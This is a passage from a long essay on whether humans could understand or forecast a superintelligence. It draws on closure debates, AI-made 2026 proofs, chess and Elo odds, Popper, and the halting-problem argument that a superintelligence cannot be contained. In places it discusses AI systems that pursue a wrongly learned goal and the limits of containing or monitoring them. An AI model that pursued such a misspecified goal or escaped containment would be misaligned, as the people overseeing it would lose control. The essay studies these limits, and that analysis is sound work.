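He also doubts that all humans are close together in ability, with superintelligence far above them. Chess players' Elo ratings, which are based on their results, range from about 300 for an early beginner to a human record of 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600, which would put the best human much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But perfect play sets a limit on chess ability, while science and engineering may have no limit or a very distant one.

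The claim about history also has a gap. Any particular step from zero to one can happen only once, but other such steps may remain. Before language existed, no creature could have identified it as missing. Vinding expects future science to bring mostly gains in accuracy, but a small gain in accuracy can require an entirely new concept. Newton's theory got the orbit of Mercury wrong by 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree). Einstein had to replace the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time to remove that error, and the new theory also implied that black holes could exist. An astronomer in 1850 who expected only more accurate measurements and predictions would have anticipated the correction to Mercury's orbit but not black holes.

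### Universal machines and universal explainers

The theory of computation gives a reason to think that no further steps remain above human understanding. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other machine of its type can. Computers that can do what this machine does differ in speed and memory, but in principle they can all compute the same things. A person with a pencil and enough paper and patience can follow the machine's rules, so in principle people can compute those things too.

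Damien Sullivan, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, used this to argue against minds that humans inherently cannot understand. He imagined a newborn superhuman to whom everything humanity has ever learned is obvious. It could explore several further layers of truth much faster than people can, but a broad-minded human with enough time might still follow it. Sullivan compared this difference to the one between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. He compared a difference in kind to the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he thought that believing in a mind so far above humans was a matter of faith.

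The physicist David Deutsch reached a bolder conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls humans "universal explainers". He argues that universality tends to arrive in a jump. Tally marks become useless for large numbers, for example, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks human creativity made a similar jump in what it can explain. If people could not follow a superhuman mind's explanation, the obstacle might be speed or memory, and people can add to both with machines. Any other obstacle would mean that human reason could not explain some of the world, and Deutsch regards that idea as equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

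Turing's theorem does not show that humans can understand everything, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but can give excellent answers to questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the characters. Searle was arguing against the idea that computers understand language, and his critics reply that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man does not. Even if they are right, a human forecaster is in the man's position. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would produce its conclusions without necessarily seeing why they were right.

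Deutsch's example also shows that a system can be universal within one domain and incomplete outside it. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but writing a half or the square root of two takes further notation. Someone who had only thought about whole numbers would not notice that anything was missing. Sullivan's thesis was that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings can comprehend the same things, but he similarly admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

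### Concepts that a mind cannot form

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard statement of the opposing view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp that property, however much time or help it has. Because minds are biological products, McGinn expects every species to be closed to some properties. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot. A property that one mind cannot grasp is still real, and another mind might grasp it easily.

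McGinn argues that humans cannot understand the property of the brain that produces consciousness. People learn about consciousness by introspection, which reveals nothing about the brain. When they study the brain with their senses and instruments, they perceive only objects in space, and no arrangement of such objects looks like an explanation of a feeling. McGinn also argues that people cannot infer the property as physicists inferred the existence of atoms. People model what they infer on what they perceive, so inference from the brain will lead only to more physical properties.

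The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey cannot understand the question of what electrons are, so it is not baffled by it. Humans do understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness, and their language lets them ask endlessly many others. This is a good objection, but it does not show that anyone who can understand a question can also understand its answer. It also does little to reassure forecasters, because the questions that never occur to them are a greater danger than the ones they can ask but not answer.

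Even if McGinn is right that humans cannot understand how neurons give rise to experience, this does little to limit forecasting, because people can predict what a surgeon or a general will do without such a theory. Closure would prevent forecasting only if it kept people from understanding things that change the world.

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge did not claim to have shown that it would, and he granted that several of his reasons for preferring the goldfish comparison depended on guesses about superhuman minds, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems. Replying to another commentator, he suggested that people might not even recognize a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. Even such a severe failure of understanding would not rule out prediction. Babylonian astronomers used centuries of records to predict eclipses without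 knowing what the sun and moon were.

### Closure in practice

A thought that humans could understand in principle may still be beyond everyone alive today. In the LessWrong post *why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod asked whether an AI could think a thought that no human could ever understand. One commenter took this to mean a thought humans couldn't understand even in a billion years. They said they had no idea, and that the answer didn't matter for the risks from AI or any other practical purpose they could think of. The commenter was right that a billion years is the wrong time limit, because forecasters have to finish before the event they are forecasting.

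A machine can be so fast that no person could repeat its computations. If it performed a million billion operations a second for an hour, a person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 114 billion years to repeat the work, roughly eight times the age of the universe. In practice, then, the universality argument depends on someone finding a much shorter explanation. Short explanations often exist. For example, a child can learn in an afternoon why there is no largest prime number, although no amount of checking individual numbers would prove it. But no theorem guarantees a short explanation for every truth, and a superintelligence might act on conclusions that have none.

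Memory could be a harder limit than speed. Psychologists estimate that people can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Experts get round this by grouping many items into one, as when a chess master sees a familiar defence where a beginner sees eight separate pieces, but learning to do this takes years of practice. Hanson's point about groups applies when a subject divides into parts, as when one engineer knows an airliner's wings and another its engines. It would not apply to an idea that makes sense only to someone who holds all the parts in mind together. Sullivan conceded that there could be ideas whose parts human memory is too small to hold. Lifespan is also a practical limit, because nobody lives long enough to learn an idea that takes 200 years.

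Deutsch would reply that people can enlarge their memories with technology. Perhaps they will, but anyone forecasting superintelligence today has to use the minds people already have.

### The ants' advisers

No human can give a sceptic an example of an option that humans could never conceive of, as Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He instead asks readers to take the position of the more intelligent species. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants conceive them, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans.

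In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters near an ant colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies to kill them. Now and then an anteater eats many of the ants before the humans kill it. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain them to the ants later, because ants have no concept of farming. In the many stories AI researchers tell about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal, such as turning everything into paperclips, people can see afterwards that they should have expected the result.

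The ants do little better when the humans are cautious. In another memoir the humans may only give advice. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus destroys the colonies. In another the humans may act, but only in ways an ant would recognize, so they lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug. In the last memoir a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the question would no longer be ants.

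The memoirs show what it would be like to lack the concepts for the options that matter, but they do not show that humans are in that position, and Conitzer does not claim that they do. He says he has assumed an AI that is to humans as humans are to ants, and he describes other possibilities. One is that language and culture, with some help from AI, can extend human understanding indefinitely. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human brains are already close to the best possible, but it would rescue humans only if they could learn everything significant. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He mentions quantum physics as possible evidence against it, because people still find it hard to grasp intuitively a century after its discovery.

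However, quantum physics counts against pessimism about forecasting, because it shows that people can make accurate predictions with a theory that feels alien to them. Physicists disagree about what the theory means, but they have used it to predict the strength of the electron's magnetism correctly to more than ten significant figures.

The ants in the story might still make some forecasts. They cannot represent a fungus, but they can tell a thriving colony from an empty one, and an adviser who could not explain the disease might still signal that danger lay in a certain direction. Similarly, a superintelligence might do things for which humans have no concepts, but humans would fully understand many of the effects they care about, such as whether they are alive and have enough to eat. They would still lack a reason to expect one of these outcomes over another.

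### Told afterwards or known beforehand

The universality arguments are mostly about what humans could learn from an explanation. A forecast has to come before the event, when there may be nobody to explain it. In the LessWrong exchange, another commenter gave the example of a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The lord has the same kind of brain as a modern chemist. He could be taught the recipe in a day, and he could understand why his walls had fallen after the fact, but neither ability would have helped him foresee it.

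The same problem affects Vinding's point about early humans. If people 50,000 years ago could have learned modern physics, they were not cognitively closed to it. But they could not have predicted a power station, because the concepts they needed did not yet exist. Humans could therefore be universal explainers and still know as little about the world after superintelligence as those people knew about the present.

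The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, thinks people today are much better placed. He argues that if history ever contained a singularity, it was the arrival of complex symbolic reasoning, which led to mathematics and science. He thinks people with these tools can say more about what might happen ten million years from now than people before symbolic reasoning could have said about the next few tens of thousands of years. This is probably true of broad limits, such as how long a signal must take to travel between stars. But more specific predictions could be better than any made before symbolic reasoning and still be poor.

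### Can people follow proofs made by AI?

AI systems solved many famous mathematical problems in 2026, and their proofs provide a partial test of whether people can understand reasoning they did not produce. Mathematics is useful for this because people can foresee a result without understanding why it is true. They often state and believe a conjecture decades before anyone can prove it.

Quantum computing offers one of the clearest successes for human understanding. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a formula of limited complexity turns a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1, and its output varies noticeably, then at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on the result. If so, an ordinary computer could imitate a quantum one on most inputs to a yes-or-no question. It would look up the most influential bit, then the next,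 and stop when no remaining bit mattered much, since the answer would by then be almost settled. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. Within days, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that experts had gone through the proof and understood it, and that four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written an exposition. Aaronson did not yet understand the proof himself, but he and Ambainis had correctly conjectured its conclusion seventeen years earlier.

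People found other proofs harder to understand. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the next day, said that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She found the proof impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness".

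Her complaints were largely about the writing, though. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and scattered its main claims over many pages. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it collected the answer from all over the paper. She could also describe the construction as a new kind of code, built recursively, that differed from the codes her field normally uses. This suggests that she was close to understanding it, unlike an ant faced with an anteater farm.

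Length is a separate obstacle to understanding. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original version, from 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread out almost as evenly as chance would make them. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need more than sixteen years to read it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Yet number theorists had believed the hypothesis for generations and had worked out many of its consequences before it was proved.

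The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is at the other extreme. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space leaves some line in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also leaves some smaller part in place, which could itself be infinite-dimensional. An Anthropic model found one that doesn't, and the paper is five pages long. The company's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. Outsiders could also check the result without following the proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how auditors unpacked the definitions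 to make sure that the formal statement matched the original question. They then ran the proof through three independent checking programs, and it passed.

Mathematicians can also act as translators. In August four of them used AI to refute a conjecture about signals that fade away. It held that a finite number of copies of such a signal, each shifted by a different amount in time and pitch, can never cancel out exactly, however much louder or softer each copy is made. Their counterexample uses twelve copies. Terence Tao notes in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026) that the four wrote the final arguments by hand and included a readable overview. Tao, who had once tried the problem himself, could see that their example lay only a little beyond the cases for which earlier mathematicians had proved the conjecture.

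None of these proofs has turned out to depend on a concept that humans cannot form. Experts have understood some of them quickly, and where they have not, bad writing or length is enough to explain the difficulty. Experts were much less reliable at predicting the results. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, and no method can get below 2, because the product of two n-by-n tables has n² entries to write down. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that the true value was 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Any computer science student can understand that answer, but many specialists had ruled it out. Most experts had also expected the wrong answer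 to a question about building quantum operations, which Aaronson helped to pose in 2007 and OpenAI settled in October.

### A sample that people chose

These results are not a fair sample of what a superior mind might think. People had already stated every one of the problems, and a problem that humans cannot state never gets onto a list of open problems. Many of the readers had also spent years preparing. An earlier batch of proofs, which OpenAI released in the summer, included a result on a problem that Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, 2026). Few people will be as well prepared to understand a superintelligence's plans for an economy.

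People also wanted answers they could check. A proof in Lean has to define every new idea in terms of older ones, down to a handful of axioms that humans wrote. Such a proof may be too long for anyone to absorb, but every concept in it has a definition that people could read. A new kind of machine or institution need not come with such definitions. Vinge once speculated that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively, and then asked what humans would do after that. The mathematics of 2026 consists almost entirely of goals that fit his description.

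The models also learned from human writing and are not superintelligent in the sense used here, so their ideas may be closer to human ones than a later system's would be.

The evidence does little to settle the dispute, because the observations are almost equally likely under both views. If humans can understand anything, they should eventually be able to follow an AI's answers to human questions. They should still be able to follow most of those answers even if some concepts are closed to them, because the questions came from the part of mathematics that humans can reach. The evidence slightly favours the universality view, since someone who believed in closure might have expected experts to be unable to follow at least one of the proofs for reasons other than length and bad writing.

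A better test would let the AI choose the questions. Models could define their own concepts, and experts could try to learn them and use them to predict something they could not predict before. Researchers have started from the other direction by looking for human concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero, although chess is also a human invention.

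## Can a weaker mind predict a stronger one?

Chess offers a precise way to study what a weaker mind can predict about a stronger one. The rules never change, everyone agrees on who has won, and the best programs have played far better than any human for about twenty years. For these reasons, much of the theory of forecasting superintelligence began with chess.

### Vinge's principle

The argument about predicting Deep Blue's moves applies more generally. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. A club player who could predict the world champion's every move could play those moves, and would therefore be at least as strong as the champion.

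The argument applies only to someone who can predict every move. Club players can guess many of a champion's moves, such as taking back a piece that the opponent has just captured. But a club player who guesses and plays 39 of the champion's 40 moves will still lose if the remaining move is a blunder. Likewise, a person could predict most of what a superintelligence does and still be far less capable, if some of the mistakes were important.

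The principle also fails in very simple games. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of tic-tac-toe. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. That is true in principle, but nobody could finish the work in time, and the entry covers only prediction without a machine. A second copy of the program could predict the moves in time, but only if it had the same position. People could run a copy of a superintelligence to see how it behaves in a test, but the copy could not show them what the original would do in the world next year, because the original would respond to events that nobody knows about in advance.

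### Identical forecasts with opposite results

If a weak chess player cannot predict a strong player's moves, it is not obvious what the weak player believes when calling the other one strong. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either man's next move, he would pick the one that looked best to him, so his forecasts for both would be the same. His belief that Kasparov is better is a forecast that Kasparov will win.

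People often predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. Astronomers predict a planet's position by working forward from where it is now, but the passenger can skip the intermediate steps. This is because the driver will choose whichever turns lead to the airport, and will choose different ones if a road is closed.

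One commenter on the essay found this unremarkable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. The commenter is right that the result requires only a system that corrects its course towards a goal, not great intelligence. More intelligence lets a system cope with more kinds of obstacle, which is why a driver can get round a closed road but a thermostat cannot repair a broken boiler.

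Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you assign a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities, so it plays a move you gave a 5% chance 5% of the time. In every position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

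Suppose a chess game depends on ten decisions, each between two moves that look equally good to you, although one is sound and the other loses. You give each move a 50% chance. Deep Blue searches far enough ahead to find the sound move every time. RandomBlue, which chooses between the two at random, finds all ten with a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Your forecasts of the individual moves were reasonable for both players, but they left out your knowledge that Deep Blue picks moves because they are good. With unlimited time to calculate, you could see which moves were sound and would no longer give them equal chances.

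If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your chances are worse than you believed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

This also answers another commenter, who pointed out that nobody can predict a pinball's bounces but it always ends up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. The odds of every bounce are enough to calculate where the ball will end up. But an observer could not calculate the result of Kasparov's game from the odds they would give to each of his moves, because they would also need to know that he was trying to win.

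### Turning a difference in skill into odds

Chess organizations calculate how likely one player is to beat another from their Elo ratings. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If a program rated 3500 plays a human rated 2800, the rating difference is 2800 − 3500 = −700, and dividing by 400 gives −1.75. Ten to the power of −1.75 is about 0.018, so the program's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.018), or about 0.98 points per game. Over a hundred games, that could mean 98 wins and two losses, or 96 wins and four draws.

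The Elo formula uses only the difference between the players' ratings. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.91, and a lead of 1,000 points raises it to 0.997. The result becomes easier to predict as the gap grows, so a more capable agent does not always make the outcome harder to predict.

The outcome of Deep Blue's most famous match was much less certain than the theory's usual example might suggest. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides on the history of computer chess, gives the score of the 1997 match as 3.5 to 2.5 in Deep Blue's favour, which corresponds under the formula to a lead of only about 58 points. The programmers could be almost sure that Deep Blue would beat them, but not that it would beat Kasparov. Similarly, if two superintelligences were about equally capable and had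 incompatible goals, knowing that both were far more intelligent than humans would not help anyone predict which would win a conflict between them.

An Elo rating is calculated from a player's past games. Nobody has observed a superintelligence trying to run an economy or win a war, so there are no results from which to calculate a similar rating for those tasks.

### What these forecasts take for granted

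Someone forecasting a chess game knows what both players want, how to tell whether they have achieved it, and what the rules let them do. People forecasting a superintelligence may not know any of these things.

Yudkowsky writes that he knows Kasparov's motivations "within the confines of the chess board". If Deep Blue's programmers had accidentally reversed a sign in its code, so that it rated losing positions as the best, it would have played to lose as skilfully as it normally played to win. Anyone who had bet on its skill would have lost money. If a forecaster does not know an agent's goal, evidence that the agent is very capable is a reason to expect a large effect, but not any particular one.

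In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people can't simply assume they know an AI's goal. If "goal" just means what a system tends to bring about, then claiming to know the goal already amounts to claiming to have predicted the behaviour. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. Given red paint, it might paint the floor, because it had actually learned to prefer red floors. They grant that writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they don't think anyone knows how to build a generally intelligent machine that way. The chess forecast therefore applies to a superintelligence only if people can find out by some other means what goal it has learned.

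Even when a system's goal is known, much about the outcome can remain uncertain if there is no agreed measure of success. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, notes that people may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. The prediction that Kasparov will win a chess game covers an enormous number of final positions, but nobody minds which one occurs. Predicting that a superintelligence will make the world better also covers many possible worlds, and people would care a great deal about the differences between them, such as whether they still had a say in how the world was run. They would also care how the superintelligence got there, because the steps it took could affect them.

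The rules of chess limit even a player who is much stronger than the forecaster. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The novice can also list the program's legal moves. White has 20 at the start of a game, so someone who knows nothing about strategy can give each a 5% chance and be certain that the list includes the move White plays. Nobody has such a list for a superintelligence acting in the world.

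A game's rules also affect how much skill can achieve. AI Impacts contrasts chess, which can be played better than any human plays it, with pinball, which it says is too difficult for any intelligent being to play well. Outside games, it is often unclear whether a task is more like chess or pinball. Finding a cure for a disease might be like chess, while forecasting the weather a year ahead might be more like pinball.

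Even without a closed set of rules, people can sometimes forecast the least that an agent will achieve. If I know one road to the airport, I can expect a better driver who wants to get there to do at least as well as I would. If human engineers could double a country's electricity supply in ten years, a superintelligence with the same resources and the same aim should be able to do it at least as quickly. The forecaster cannot use this reasoning to work out the most that a superintelligence might achieve.

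### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

Some writers think that logic rules out such forecasts altogether. The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument for this in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against historicism, his term for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found laws that can be used to predict the course of history. McDonough (2021) sets out the argument in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*. Popper holds that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the future course of human history, that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

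McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. Marx faced a further problem, because his own books were new knowledge. Capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and try to correct them before a revolution came.

The important premise is that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by Naimisha Forest, quotes Popper as writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". It explains that if someone in 1957 had clearly understood the internet and how it would work, the internet would already have been part of what was known in 1957. Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a logical proof, but said he had proved elsewhere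 that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the premise is true only by definition. Anything people correctly predict stops counting as future knowledge, so the definition can't show how much they still don't know. The article compares Popper to a professor who says students will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that there are any such questions.

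Popper established that nobody can know the full content of a discovery before anyone has made it. People can still estimate how likely a discovery is, or predict what it will do. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it.

Popper allowed for predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. He said he had refuted the prediction of history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence it. Superintelligence would leave much less of history outside that influence. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in a few years, new knowledge could influence almost everything that happened in those years. Popper's argument therefore gives some support to the moderate claim. That support depends on the amount of new knowledge, so it would be just as strong if many human scientists had made the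 same discoveries.

### Programs whose behaviour nobody can decide

Mathematics provides stricter limits on prediction. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that someone had written a checker that could. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The contrary program runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When it is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no checker can always be right.

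Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this result to superintelligence. They considered a procedure that could decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm humans. If an instruction to harm someone is added to the end of a program that cannot otherwise affect the outside world, the combined program does harm only if the original one stops, since otherwise it never reaches the last instruction. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

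Some programs are predictable despite Turing's theorem. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that any attempted solution to the halting problem must fail in infinitely many cases, but may still answer correctly for some inputs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes a similar point. Anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers need to understand particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

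Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replied that designers could in principle build one that doesn't do this. It added that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this reply. They point out that people build reliable calculators even though no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will always behave like one. But they think an advanced intelligence could probably run any program, and that anyone who claims to have proved it safe has to account for that ability.

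It is reasonable to demand this of someone who promises certainty, but a forecaster promises less. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that approximate methods might, at best, leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A forecaster who predicted whether a machine would harm people and was wrong once in a thousand times would have solved most of the problem.

The theorem also applies however intelligent the program is. Some very small programs are extremely hard to predict. Mathematicians study "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping among all machines with the same number of internal states. They did not prove until 2024 that the longest run of any five-state machine that eventually stops is 47,176,870 steps. A superintelligence might settle cases like this far more quickly, but it could not write a checker that works for all programs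 either. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine, however intelligent, will compute anything that Turing's simple machines cannot. If so, people can predict that a superintelligence will not solve undecidable problems.

Fox also disputes how widely the theorem applies. Alfonseca and colleagues relied partly on a 1953 result by Henry Gordon Rice, which showed that no general method can decide whether a program computes a function with a given property, unless all programs do or none do. Fox argues that this result does not in general settle whether we can decide if a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. Such questions may be undecidable, but each would need a separate argument.

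The animal comparison depends on one mind being weaker than the other. Undecidability applies even when the two are equal, so it cannot explain why a superintelligence would be harder to forecast than a word processor.

### Exact decisions and broad outcomes

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof that depends on the gap in intelligence. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

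This argument extends Vinge's principle from chess to everything and has the same limits. At most, it shows that no unaided person can precisely and consistently predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Yampolskiy writes that better-than-random statistical predictions may still be possible, and that people may be able to predict an overall outcome without knowing every step. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can still make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

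He also suggests, as a simple rule, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This rule is a poor guide to the results of chess games. A beginner watching the 3500-rated program play a 2800-rated human would struggle to predict the program's moves, but would seldom be surprised by who won.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to rule out prediction even for one particular intelligent system. They assume that no such system can know with certainty what it will decide before it has thought the decision through. If humans had a fairly simple method for predicting whether the system would do harm, the system could run that method on itself and know its decision in advance. This would contradict their assumption, so they conclude that no such method can exist.

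They admit that the argument does not rule out probabilistic predictions. A person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. They therefore add a separate objection to probabilistic methods, based on a theorem that anything which successfully controls a system must contain a model of it. They worry that a good enough model of a superintelligence would be as dangerous as the original. But the theorem is about control, and forecasters can give useful odds for things they cannot control, as meteorologists do for rain.

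A system's overall behaviour can be predictable even when its details are not. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change state according to simple rules. For some automata, the only way to find the exact state of every cell after a million steps is to run all million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld combined neighbouring cells into blocks and found that the blocks sometimes followed simpler rules, which let them predict the large-scale pattern without tracking every cell.

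Some complicated processes may have no simple large-scale description. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to find one for their automaton, and they could check it by running the automaton. The Elo formula similarly ignores the moves in a chess game and predicts only the score, and players have tested it over a very large number of games. Forecasters have no earlier examples of a world with superintelligence on which to test such a description.

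## What have superhuman chess and Go programs shown?

The closest forecasters have come to experiencing superintelligence is seeing programs surpass the best human players of chess and Go. Some people who expect superintelligence to be partly foreseeable base their case on one of these programs, AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and played random moves, then improved by playing against itself, so any resemblance between its chess and human chess does not come from copying.

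According to this argument, AlphaZero could beat all the world's grandmasters working together, yet much about chess stayed the same. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no secret shortcut to winning. After trying out a few continuations, experts can explain the pros and cons of most of its moves. It lost some games to Stockfish, the leading conventional program. Human players picked up a few habits from it, such as advancing the outermost pawn on the king's side, but otherwise played much as before. If superintelligence is like this, it will do what people already do, but better and more consistently. It will also have limits, just as AlphaZero should lose to a grandmaster if it starts without its queen.

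### AlphaZero's record

AlphaZero did lose 24 games to Stockfish, but those games came from an unusual test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the programs first played 100 games from the normal starting position, of which AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The programs then had to start from each of the twelve openings most popular with humans, for 100 games each. AlphaZero lost five of the 600 games it played as white and 19 of the 600 it played as black. Scientific American reported that in a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

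We can infer little about how humans would do against AlphaZero from Stockfish's losses to it, since Stockfish was far stronger than any human. Their many draws are more informative. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a player that seldom makes a serious mistake can draw against a much better one. In activities without such a limit, a more capable agent could gain a larger advantage.

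The evidence supports the claim about openings well. Each of the twelve openings appears more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games, and AlphaZero found all of them on its own and played them often during training. AlphaZero also chose moves in a more human way than Stockfish did. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on its neural network to pick out the promising ones.

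*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared AlphaZero's training with five centuries of recorded games and found that humans and AlphaZero came to play similar openings in opposite ways. Players before 1800 nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn, and later generations added alternatives. AlphaZero began by choosing among all 20 legal first moves with about equal probability, then discarded the bad ones.

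The team also trained AlphaZero four times, starting from different random numbers, and compared how each version answered the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings. Two versions strongly preferred the traditional reply, giving it a probability of 86% or more, and the other two preferred the Berlin defence just as strongly. Human experts had long thought the Berlin slightly inferior, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, made it fashionable. Someone who knew chess theory could have named both replies in advance, but could not have worked out from theory which one a new training run would settle on.

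### Human ideas inside the network

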